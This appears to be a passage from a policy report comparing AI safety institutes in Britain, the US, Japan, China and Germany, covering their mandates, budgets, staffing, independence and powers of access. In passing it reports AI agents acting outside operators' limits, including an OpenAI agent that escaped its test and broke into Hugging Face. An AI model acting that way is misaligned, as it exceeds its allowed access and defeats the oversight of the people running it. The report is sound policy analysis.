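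On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the bill on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as much broader, letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and penalise those that refused. The two descriptions are compatible, because governments often take a wide power for a narrow purpose and promise to fill in the details later. Smith reasonably objected that Parliament would have very little time to examine the power.

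Even on Smith's reading, the amendment would not clearly let the institute test a model before anyone outside the developer has used it, which is when the institute most wants to test it. A developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company used its model, but that route is better suited to investigating models already in use.

A month after the amendment appeared, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The other gaps included the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to halt a model's deployment. The committee praised the institute's research but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's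 safety. It recommended legislation and an international convention, which Britain could pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

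Smith's main argument against new powers is that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and that developers may respond to regulation by releasing them late in Britain or not at all. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. These figures give her limited support, because Britain had no law on frontier models that could have caused its delays, and the EU's figure is only four percentage points higher. They do suggest that companies sometimes delay or withhold models in particular markets, and Britain is a smaller market than the EU.

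A right of access would work best against a company that finds testing inconvenient but wants British customers. The September dispute was a harder case because the request came from the companies' own government. A British law would have given them a reason to refuse the White House, or at least to ask for a compromise. But it could not have protected them from American retaliation, and a company forced to choose would probably side with Washington.

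## The US center: standards, testing and political control

The US testing body is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and is much smaller than the UK institute. Like the UK institute, it has no statutory basis and cannot compel companies to do anything. It has had three names since 2023, and its tasks also changed when it was first renamed.

### The safety institute of 2023

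In its founding announcement, the Commerce Department said the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, and for authenticating AI-generated content so that people can tell a real photograph from a synthetic one. It would also give researchers places to test models for "emerging AI risks" and address "known impacts". The first phrase covers risks such as AI helping someone make nerve agents, and the second could cover harms such as biased hiring software. The institute was also supposed to coordinate with similar bodies in allied countries.

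According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute started with a budget of $10 million, and Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024. More than 280 organisations, including the main AI developers, joined a consortium to support its work, and two of those developers signed testing agreements.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. The institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it and could keep it without the order. But its position was weak, and the new administration left it out of the Paris summit a few weeks later.

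### CAISI and the list of June 2025

In late May 2025 the administration was planning to rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was already publicly describing its purpose, in remarks quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He said people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but "we're not going to regulate it".

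Five days after the Axios report, on 3 June, Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and "safety" had gone. The official task list, which the American nonprofit SSTI reproduced, was as follows:

- Serve as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research.
- Help write guidelines on the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
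- Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
- Assess American and rival countries' AI systems, and how widely people are adopting foreign ones.
- Look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in rivals' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to get in or take control.
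- Develop evaluation methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.
- Represent US interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

The center still tested models by agreement and worked on standards, and the U.S. Department of Commerce kept it within NIST. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He also told lawmakers that the center needed enough money and authority to do the job.

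Carvao found Lutnick's statement somewhat contradictory because Lutnick promised both that the center would uphold national security standards and that these standards would not limit innovators. The two promises are compatible if the standards are voluntary, since companies can ignore any they dislike, but then the promise to uphold them means little.

The list no longer included authenticating content or addressing known impacts, and the word "demonstrable" narrowed the rest. Experts can demonstrate that a model helps with hacking by having it hack something, but nobody can do this for a loss of control until it has at least partly happened. The words "such as" still allowed the center to study loss of control.

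The center's work mostly consists of finding things out or writing them down, but resisting foreign regulation requires it to take a side. Officials who tell European governments that American models need no further regulation will be in an awkward position if their colleagues find a serious fault in one. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The US center has a similar but milder conflict, since it does not regulate anyone.

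### CAISSI and the list of late 2026

The center took its third name from an executive order. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

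NIST does not seem to have announced the center's new name separately, but the renaming happened within two weeks of the order, and probably in the first few days. NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), keeps its original publication date, but NIST last edited it on 30 September, a day after the order. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name by 12 October. On 16 October the name was on an official document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the center wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency.

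The mandate did not change with the name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same tasks in the same order as the June 2025 version, but "SI" has replaced "AI", and general references to NIST staff have replaced the name of one NIST laboratory. A copy of the page that Longterm Wiki stored in April 2026 already included the second edit, so that edit predates the new name.

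The new name is misleading for anyone who knows the field. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, but the center mostly tests commercial models that are already available or soon will be. The order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, as Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out.

### Ten million dollars and an acting head

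*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. The US safety institute started with the same sum in 2024, when there were fewer models to test and they were far less capable.

On these figures, the United States, home to most of the leading developers, spends perhaps twice as much on its center as Australia does on its institute. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, a modest assumption for this field, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computers. The center can presumably borrow experts and equipment from other agencies, so it can do somewhat more than its own budget would allow. But borrowed staff have other work, and their own agencies can call them back.

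The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and dismissed him within days. The Ukrainian news report *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) names him as Collin Burns and cites Washington Post sources who said officials had pushed him out because he used to work at Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration.

If that is the reason, it could cause problems well beyond one appointment. Many of the people who can evaluate a frontier model learned how at a company that builds one, as several of the UK institute's leaders did. A rule against hiring from any developer would exclude many qualified candidates, but it would at least be consistent. If the rule applied only to the developer currently out of favour, staff would see that their careers depend on politics.

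Burns's successor was Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), a Commerce Department official indicated that the appointment had been interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Raman had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, and NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation only two weeks before Fall left. He also runs the rest of NIST, whose work ranges from official time to fire safety.

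In July, Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but they had not done so by 8 November. An acting head can sign documents and approve tests, but is in a weak position to argue for a bigger budget or to tell a developer that its launch date leaves too little time for testing.

Other parts of the government acted before the center had recovered. In July the White House started a programme to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities. The center was not among the federal bodies it named, although cybersecurity is the first risk on the center's list. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach to AI in August.

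### What the center still publishes

According to a June 2026 report, summarised by Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. The Associated Press's statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The center's later publications are consistent with the original, narrower report.

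For the period before June, NIST lists the center's April evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and its technical papers on subjects such as the statistics of evaluations. The center still produced guidance after June. Its October document with the two security agencies contains ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside the limits their operators set. The center thus addressed a form of loss of control, probably because the summer's incidents had provided evidence of the risk.

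The newest publication, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on 24 November, more than two weeks after the Associated Press story. It is a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it, and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is a central question in weapons testing, where a model that recites facts from a textbook provides little uplift to someone who already has the book.

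After news of the halt, the center continued to publish guidance on testing and reported on at least one foreign model. Its web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, several days after the news. The center does not seem to have published new results for the leading American models.

The center could have a legitimate reason to publish an assessment of GLM-5.2 but not of unreleased American models. Anyone can download and test GLM-5.2, so an official assessment reveals little. A report on an unreleased American model might reveal its developer's trade secrets or help criminals choose the best model for hacking banks. But a government that only wanted to publicize its competitors' faults would make the same choices, and a single assessment is not enough to tell which explanation is right. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had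 stopped. In November, the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

### The argument about independence

Reuters reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but both describe a shift toward White House oversight of the center.

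Critics fear that officials might soften or change the center's findings to please AI companies, according to ABC News. They assume that the findings matter to policy and that a political office has reasons to play them down, so they conclude that the closer the center is to such an office, the less anyone can rely on its reports.

The center's findings matter, within limits, because officials have little else from a neutral party, assuming the center is neutral. According to Reuters, the center has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment. Trump has otherwise asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" without explaining how anyone will check on them, so there are few other official results. The center's findings are not binding, and other agencies handle the classified tests.

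The administration may also have reasons to mute them. The White House says it wants the US to keep its lead in the technology. A damning report on a leading American model, published a week before the model's launch, would please Chinese competitors and hurt the developer's investors. Cairncross's office has already shown a preference for secrecy. In September the administration reached an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for documents about the testing framework, but the office later declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

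Political incentives can also favour exaggeration rather than silence. An administration in dispute with a company might want that company's model to look worse than it is. This worry is plausible if officials really did remove Burns over his time at Anthropic. Political pressure could therefore distort the center's findings in either direction, and critics who mention only deference to industry understate the danger.

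The conclusion does not quite follow from these assumptions, because it also depends on the move closer giving the White House a power it did not have before. The center was never legally independent, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its head reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the commerce secretary, who reports to the president. The reported halt in June happened while the center was still under Commerce, although Lutnick had already invited the two White House officials to help run it.

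The longer reporting chain makes political interference harder, though not impossible. A presidential adviser who wants a paragraph removed must persuade the Commerce Department, which must persuade NIST, which must persuade the scientists who wrote it. Each of them can refuse, ask for the request in writing, or call a journalist. Direct reporting removes most of these steps, and that makes interference easy enough to justify concern.

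Muting findings also does different damage from altering them. Suppose the center tests ten American models, finds three of them dangerous, and publishes only the seven good results. Every published report is accurate, and officials who see all ten are well informed, but the public is badly misled. If someone rewrites the three bad reports, the officials are misled too. The reported halt and the gap in the center's publications are some evidence of muting, but there is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding.

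People who favour the move reply that it could bring the center prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the center's leadership closer to where AI decisions are made. This is plausible, since a tester whose warnings reach the president's advisers the same day may prevent more harm than one who publishes excellent reports the advisers don't read. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, so the industry might be easy to persuade.

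Britain offers some support for this reply. The UK institute still published a great deal while Jade Leung worked for both it and the prime minister, so closeness to power doesn't necessarily stop an institute from publishing. But most of the companies the UK institute tests are American, so a bad result does less political damage to British ministers than it would to the White House.

The reply also leaves the original worry largely untouched. The center could become richer, better staffed and more influential, and still publish nothing unwelcome. Several kinds of evidence would help to settle whether the move does more good or harm:

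- **Money.** Congress sets the budget, but the president proposes one. If the next proposal still gives the center about $10 million, the promised benefit has not arrived.
- **Unwelcome results.** The most reassuring sign would be an unfavourable report on an American model from a company on good terms with the White House.
- **Comparison with Britain.** The two bodies have sometimes tested the same model. If the American results were consistently milder, or harsher for one company only, that would be hard to explain innocently. The comparison works only if both publish.
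- **Drafts.** Congress or the Commerce Department's inspector general could compare what the scientists wrote with what the center released or passed on.

The critics have the better case about publication, based on the evidence so far. Supporters cannot cite any extra funding, though a few months is too short to judge a federal budget.

A firm rule on publication may matter more than physical distance from the White House. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, also belongs to a department run by a political appointee. It routinely publishes its crash data, so people would notice a missing result. The US center could similarly publish every result after a fixed delay, with dangerous details removed. An adviser would then have to break the rule publicly to suppress a report.

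### Renaming, redirecting and emptying

Congress established NIST by statute, but the Commerce Department set up the center inside NIST without one. The department can therefore reorganise the center much as a company reorganises a division.

Renaming the center is the easiest change to make. In 2025 the commerce secretary did it with an announcement, made "under the direction of President Trump" according to a slide from NIST (2025). The 2026 renaming seems to have required even less, because the order on vocabulary applied to the whole executive branch and the center was one of many bodies with "AI" in its name.

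The government can redirect the center publicly or quietly. In 2025 the department published a new task list, so anyone could compare it with the old one and object. The reported halt of June 2026 did not change the list. The center's web page still includes assessments of American systems among its tasks, and the center may well be carrying them out, but the list does not require it to publish them.

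A government can leave a public body's name and website in place while removing what it needs to do its work. It can leave the director's post vacant, hold the budget flat while the work grows, and move experienced staff elsewhere. Losing three senior officials would seriously weaken a center that can afford a few dozen people. Each step can have an innocent explanation, such as the end of an interim appointment or a coordination problem, and perhaps all of these explanations are true, but the center would be just as weak.

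Congress can resist by controlling funding and asking questions, and several bills would give the center a legal basis. A statute could fix its name and tasks, and a statutory duty to publish would have made the June halt illegal, or at least much harder to carry out quietly. No statute could guarantee a good director, and presidents often leave statutory posts vacant or fill them with acting officials for long periods.

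The lack of a statute has also had advantages. The Biden administration could announce the institute in 2023 without waiting for Congress, which might have taken years. In 2025 its successor, which disliked the word "safety", could keep most of the work by renaming the institute. If a law had fixed the original name and mandate, the same officials might have preferred to let the institute decline.

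## Japan, China and Germany: coordinating existing bodies

The UK institute and the US center employ people to test AI models. Japan, China and Germany looked for a way to connect laboratories and agencies that already had some expertise in AI.

A coordinating body connects ministries, agencies and laboratories but does little testing of its own. Every institute does some coordinating. Even the UK institute gets help from the security agencies, but it could still test models without its partners, whereas a coordinating body would be left with only a secretariat. India's hub-and-spoke institute and the French network INESIA are also coordinating bodies.

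A coordinating body can be an AI safety institute if its members carry out a common programme. Japan's meets this condition, Germany's probably does, and it is doubtful whether China's does.

### Japan

Japan founded its institute in February 2024, according to an overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). The founding followed the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries agreed on a common policy framework for advanced AI.

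The Japanese institute's secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that works on cybersecurity and IT skills, rather than a separate agency, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The Cabinet Office and 12 other ministries and agencies discuss policy in a liaison conference and a steering committee, and the government gives the institute directives. Those involved include the police and the ministries for defence, health, agriculture and transport. Much of the expertise comes from five public organisations that have partnership agreements with the institute. They are IPA and four research organisations, including RIKEN and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST).

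The stated role of Japan's institute is to help the government by studying AI safety, evaluation methods and standards, to gather information from industry and universities, and to work with its counterparts abroad. It defines safety broadly to include fairness, privacy and transparency, and the risks it aims to reduce include psychological and economic ones. Its scope therefore still includes some of the social harms that the UK institute dropped from its own in 2025.

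Most of the institute's published work is guidance for companies that build or use AI systems. One guide describes what to look for when evaluating a system. The institute expanded it in March 2025 to cover multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, more fully. Another guide explains red-teaming and now comes with detailed procedures and reports based on a trial with a prototype system, so that companies can repeat the steps.

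These guides were hard to apply. An insurer that wanted to test its customer chatbot, for example, first had to turn their general advice into specific test questions, which took expertise and some trial and error. In September 2025 the institute released a free evaluation tool with test data. Its source code is public, so an insurer can add questions about its own policies.

About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements to the tool. The Japan AI Safety Institute's (2026) summary of their work describes two kinds of failure. "Unsafe AI" harms users and society, and damages the reputation of the companies behind it. "Safe but inconvenient AI" is so awkward or expensive that people stop using it or the business is no longer profitable. Convenience is a reasonable concern for a company selling a chatbot, though few people who test whether AI will help with nerve agents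 worry much about it.

Japan's guides and tool help companies evaluate their own AI systems more consistently. This is useful, particularly for the many firms that only build products on models made by others, but it does not give the government an independent evaluation.

The institute's other publications cover topics such as responding to AI incidents, keeping training data accurate and appointing a chief AI officer. Members of its standards team also chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese AI standards.

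The partner organisations do their own research. According to a list published by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025), RIKEN studies adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, and ways to make machine learning more reliable. AIST writes guidelines and standards, and IPA surveys trends in AI security. RIKEN would probably study adversarial attacks without the institute, so the list does not show how much the coordination adds. The shared projects are better evidence of its effect. In October 2025, the institute launched an effort across several organisations to build common safety benchmarks, with subcommittees working on test design and sample data.

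The institute has done little testing of frontier models. It has taken part in joint exercises with institutes abroad and in a red-teaming event in Singapore. But in March 2026 it was still planning an environment for third-party evaluation, which it hoped would lead to tests of how people could abuse frontier models. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. Five months later, it still described cooperation with companies on safety assessments as something Japan needed to explore, so the memorandum had probably not led to regular testing.

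The Japanese institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, including part-timers. It estimated that the UK institute had about 200 people, and that the US center and the EU AI Office had about 60 each. These estimates are rough, and the one for the AI Office is less than half the Commission's own figure.

Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* reported on a draft plan to double the institute's staff "immediately", and the cabinet approved the plan on 23 December 2025. Three months later the institute still had about 30 staff. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* reports that the prime minister wants to go further and make the institute about as large as the UK's. The Japanese institute says that AI experts are scarce and that limits on civil servants' pay make them harder to hire.

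The Japanese institute has some problems that money would not solve. It calls itself a "virtual organization" and admits that its many partners and layers of governance make it "difficult to respond flexibly and promptly". The partners also have different rules and computer systems for handling information. If a developer offered Japan one week with an unreleased model, the institute would have to work out whose staff could see it, on whose computers and under whose confidentiality rules, and some of the week might pass before testing began.

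### China

The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted at the Paris summit in February 2025. The word "Association" may suggest more of an organisation than there is. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the Chinese name literally translates as "network". Its official address and phone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where many of its leading staff have positions.

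DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* lists several other prominent members:

- Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development, which are research bodies under the industry ministry.

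The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which brings together much of the capital's technical AI work, is also a member of the association. The Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance and a similarly named group in Shanghai are not. Both started only a few months before the association, and DigiChina could not tell how the association would affect their work or that of its members.

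According to AI Frontiers, two of the members, the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT, evaluate AI systems for risk-related properties, among their other functions. DigiChina found that several members already did the kinds of work expected of a safety institute, including technical research, evaluations and standards. But these are the members' own activities, and the Shanghai laboratory could presumably continue its evaluations if the association closed.

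AI Frontiers attributes the coalition design to political pragmatism. Choosing one of these prestigious organisations as the national institute might well have annoyed the others, and a new laboratory would have competed with all of them for researchers.

Much of the association's early visible activity was aimed at foreigners. On 11 February 2025 it hosted an official side event at the Paris summit, organised by the Qi Zhi Institute and a Tsinghua institute. *China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, gives the theme as "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application", which does not mention safety. It also puts "development" before "safety" in the association's name, though this may be a translator's choice.

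Observers disagree about whether the association is a safety institute. A note added to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* in August 2025 called it China's "official" counterpart to the institutes elsewhere. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called it an institute in its title but credited researchers with building it. Elmgren and Guest also worked on the IAPS paper, so the two judgments are not independent. Writing in the newsletter Geopolitechs, an attendee at the summit said only that the association seemed to be China's response to the British and American institutes. DigiChina thought its function was still unclear.

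The disagreement is partly about what the question means. A foreign official who wants to discuss AI risks with China needs to know whom to invite, and "official counterpart" is a good answer for that purpose. But the association could fill that role without having a testing programme.

The association's independence from the government is also hard to judge. Research institutions founded it, but two of its members work for the industry ministry, and its side event was an official part of a summit to which Xi Jinping had sent a vice premier. In China, a formally academic body can still speak for the state. Singer and colleagues called the association's emergence "a pivotal moment" for the governance of frontier AI in China, but expected its influence to depend on how it handled challenges at home and tensions abroad.

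The association fits the coordinating type well. Based on evidence from 2025, it does not yet qualify as an AI safety institute, because the tests are its members' own and there is little sign of a common programme. This could have changed in 2026, and a test report in the association's own name, using several members' laboratories, would be good evidence of a change.

### Germany

Germany has had a provisional AI safety institute since 31 August 2026. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) traces it to the Seoul summit of May 2024, where Germany endorsed a statement supporting such institutes. The National Security Council, formed in 2025 to coordinate security policy across the government, decided to create one more than two years later, on 8 June 2026.

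Germany's immediate reason for setting up an AI safety institute was probably Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic delayed the release because the model was skilled at hacking, and the German government did not get access at first, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. The UK institute did get access, and was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release, according to CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*. Germans were meanwhile debating whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system (Wählisch, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, 2026). The industry association Bitkom opens its *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) by complaining that the government lacked a sufficiently detailed picture of what frontier models could do.

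Germany had AI experts but did not get early access to the model that people were worried about. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had led the government's work on AI security. It says it has many teams working on AI, on topics from traffic sign recognition to neural networks in general, and it helps run a yearly workshop on auditing AI systems.

Germany's digital and interior ministries set up the country's AI safety institute together. It began work in Berlin without fanfare, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). In its first phase, the institute is a "nucleus" that draws on two existing agencies. The BSI handles cybersecurity and the Federal Network Agency handles broader safety issues, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). Together they examine leading models for cyber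 risks and, increasingly, for loss of control.

The Federal Network Agency is a slightly surprising choice because it mainly regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways, whereas dpa's story on Newswav explained "safety" as making sure that models do not become dangerous for humanity. However, Germany has also made the agency its central authority for enforcing the EU's AI Act, so it needs AI specialists anyway.

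The division between the two agencies may be hard to maintain, because a single incident can fall under both. When the OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, the hack was a cybersecurity matter and the agent's escape from its test was a loss of control. If both agencies examine such cases, someone has to decide whose conclusion the government acts on.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) also has an Institute for AI Safety and Security, with sites in Sankt Augustin and Ulm. Its researchers work on AI that complies with safety standards, on cybersecurity in shared data systems, and on autonomous transport and logistics, according to DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security*. They could advise the government on self-driving vehicles. Despite its name, the institute is not Germany's counterpart to the UK institute, because it does not concentrate on frontier models and is not part of the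 nucleus.

The new institute's tasks are still somewhat open. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that it would assess AI risks, examine laws for use in a crisis and encourage exchange with other countries. The National Security Council seems to have been thinking mainly of cybersecurity. The official announcement in August added the opportunities of advanced AI to the institute's remit, along with a duty to share security findings with business and civil society. The government plans to give the institute more staff and more subjects in a second phase.

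Which models to examine is also an open question. Pralle and colleagues argue against copying the AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They give the example of genome language models, which learn from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text and might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. A definition centred on chatbots would miss them. A very wide definition, however, could give a small institute so much to study that it would test very little.

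### The debate on a permanent German institute

The German debate is largely about how the institute should be organised. Most participants, including Bitkom and the researchers whose concept CERTAIN describes, want a scientific body without regulatory powers. In *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), OpenAI registered with the German parliament as a lobbyist for such a body and offered its experience from abroad. OpenAI may have wanted both competent advice about its models and a tester that could not fine it.

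Kevin Baum, one of the researchers behind the concept, warned against building "another centre" that would only add to fragmentation. His concern is sensible because Germany already has many publicly funded AI groups, but it leaves open whether Germany should coordinate them or build one institute strong enough to lead them.

The most serious objection to the current arrangement is that both host agencies, the BSI and the Federal Network Agency, have enforcement powers. If a developer showed the institute an unreleased model in confidence, the Network Agency might use what it learned to ask the European Commission to take action. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies, not information about particular developers.

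This would be a good rule for an independent institute, but it is hard to apply to a nucleus whose capacity comes from those same agencies. An official who discovers a serious weakness while working for the institute will still know about it back at the regulator. The BSI has said that the institute will not carry out regulatory or market surveillance tasks, which is somewhat reassuring, but a cautious developer would also want a promise about what the agencies themselves will do with the information.

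Pralle and colleagues propose making the institute a limited company owned entirely by the federal government. They have two practical problems in mind:

- **Pay.** Federally funded bodies normally may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees earn, which makes it hard to compete with AI companies. One industry report found that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists had risen by 45% since 2023.
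- **Budgets.** Research priorities can change within weeks, while federal money usually comes in annual portions for fixed purposes.

Their model is SPRIND, a federally owned company that funds high-risk innovation. A special law lets SPRIND pay more on its own authority when there are compelling reasons, and carry part of its money over into the next year. The government would still appoint the institute's executive director and, as the only shareholder, could issue instructions.

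Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that these freedoms would come from a special law, not from the company form itself. They leave open whether a public agency could have similar freedoms. In July 2026 the government said it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term legal structure.

Proposed budgets range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, roughly what the UK institute gets. The permanent institute's location is also in question. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and the Saarland for Saarbrücken, where the state government offered to pay the rent for a while. Saarbrücken has two Max Planck Institutes and several AI and security research centres. The ministries are in Berlin, and the institute should probably be close to them because it may have to brief them on classified matters at short notice.

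### Instructions, testing and compulsion

The arrangements in the three countries look like this:

| | Japan | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gives instructions** | The Cabinet Office and other ministries | Not clear; research institutions founded the association, and Tsinghua is its hub | The digital and interior ministries, after a decision by the National Security Council |
| **Who tests** | Mostly companies, using the institute's guides and tool; the institute plans to do more itself | Member laboratories, including the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT | The BSI and the Federal Network Agency |
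| **Who can compel companies** | The government, to a limited extent | State regulators | The two host agencies within their own fields, and the EU AI Office for general-purpose models |

None of the coordinating bodies can compel a company to do anything. In Japan this causes little confusion, because the institute's host agency is not an AI regulator either. But the institute will give technical support to official investigations under Japan's AI law, which could make companies somewhat more careful about what they tell it. Germany's coordinating body, by contrast, currently consists of two agencies that do have powers to compel companies.

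Germany's arrangement also has the advantage that the agency that can act will hear quickly if the institute finds something alarming. Wählisch stresses that the institute's usefulness will depend on many questions that ministers have not yet answered. An important one is what should happen after a serious finding, which developers will want to know before they hand over a model.

### The case for and against coordination

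The main argument for coordination is that experts are scarce. If a country has only a few dozen people who can evaluate a frontier model, moving them to a new institute does not add to that number. A new German institute that hired the BSI's best AI specialists, for example, would weaken the BSI. Coordination lets these specialists advise on frontier models while continuing their other work.

Coordinating existing bodies is also quick. The German nucleus was already working in early August, less than two months after the decision to create it. Setting up a company under its own law would have taken much longer.

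Using existing bodies saves money at first, but the saving may not last. The Daily Tribune's *Germany to create AI safety agency* says existing structures are being used "to maximize efficiency", and a secretariat of 30 people costs less than a national laboratory. But part of the saving comes from doing less. The Japanese institute is cheap partly because it has tested few frontier models. If Germany eventually spends €75 million a year, it will have saved little compared with Britain.

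The main argument against coordination is that no single body is responsible for the result. Suppose the German nucleus examines a model and raises no concerns, and criminals then use it to shut down a hospital's computers. The BSI might say it had tested the abilities it was asked about. The Network Agency might say hacking was the BSI's subject, and each ministry might say the other was responsible. All of these statements could be true, and it would still be unclear who should have warned the hospital.

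The German government accepts the general principle that it should be clear who must do what in an emergency. Zinn (2026) stresses this need when describing the government's plans for cyber defence. An institute that two ministries set up and two agencies run does not obviously provide that clarity.

A coordinating body can still have someone clearly in charge. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that American agencies had held separate pieces of information about the hijackers, and that nobody had been responsible for putting them together. The United States responded by creating a counterterrorism center. Many of its staff came from the existing agencies, but it had its own director, whose job was to combine the agencies' information. Countries that coordinate AI testing across existing bodies could likewise give one person the authority to choose the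 tests, settle disagreements and sign the conclusions.

A director would not solve the problem of confidential access, because each additional partner means more people who might see an unreleased model and another set of rules for protecting it. Companies can reasonably hesitate to share secrets with a network, and Japan's experience suggests that the partners also find the different rules awkward.

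Japan and Germany both seem to regard coordination as a first step. Japan plans to double its staff and do its own AI evaluations, and Germany plans a larger institute in its second phase. This is some evidence that coordination alone was not enough, but it isn't very strong, because both governments have also been watching the UK institute and may simply want one like it.

The best arrangement probably depends on the task. Standards, company guides and long-term research benefit from many partners, and a delay of a few weeks rarely matters to them. Testing an unreleased model requires a small group that works under one set of confidentiality rules and can start at once. A coordinating body could still have such a group. For a country like Japan, using the first new posts to staff it would be better than using them to enlarge the secretariat.

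## How an institute tests a model

A government test of an unreleased model begins with an agreement with the developer, because neither the UK institute nor the US center can demand access. The testers then receive some version of the model, choose tasks, compare the results with what people or older models can do, tell the developer what they found, and publish some of it. The developer can influence nearly every step.

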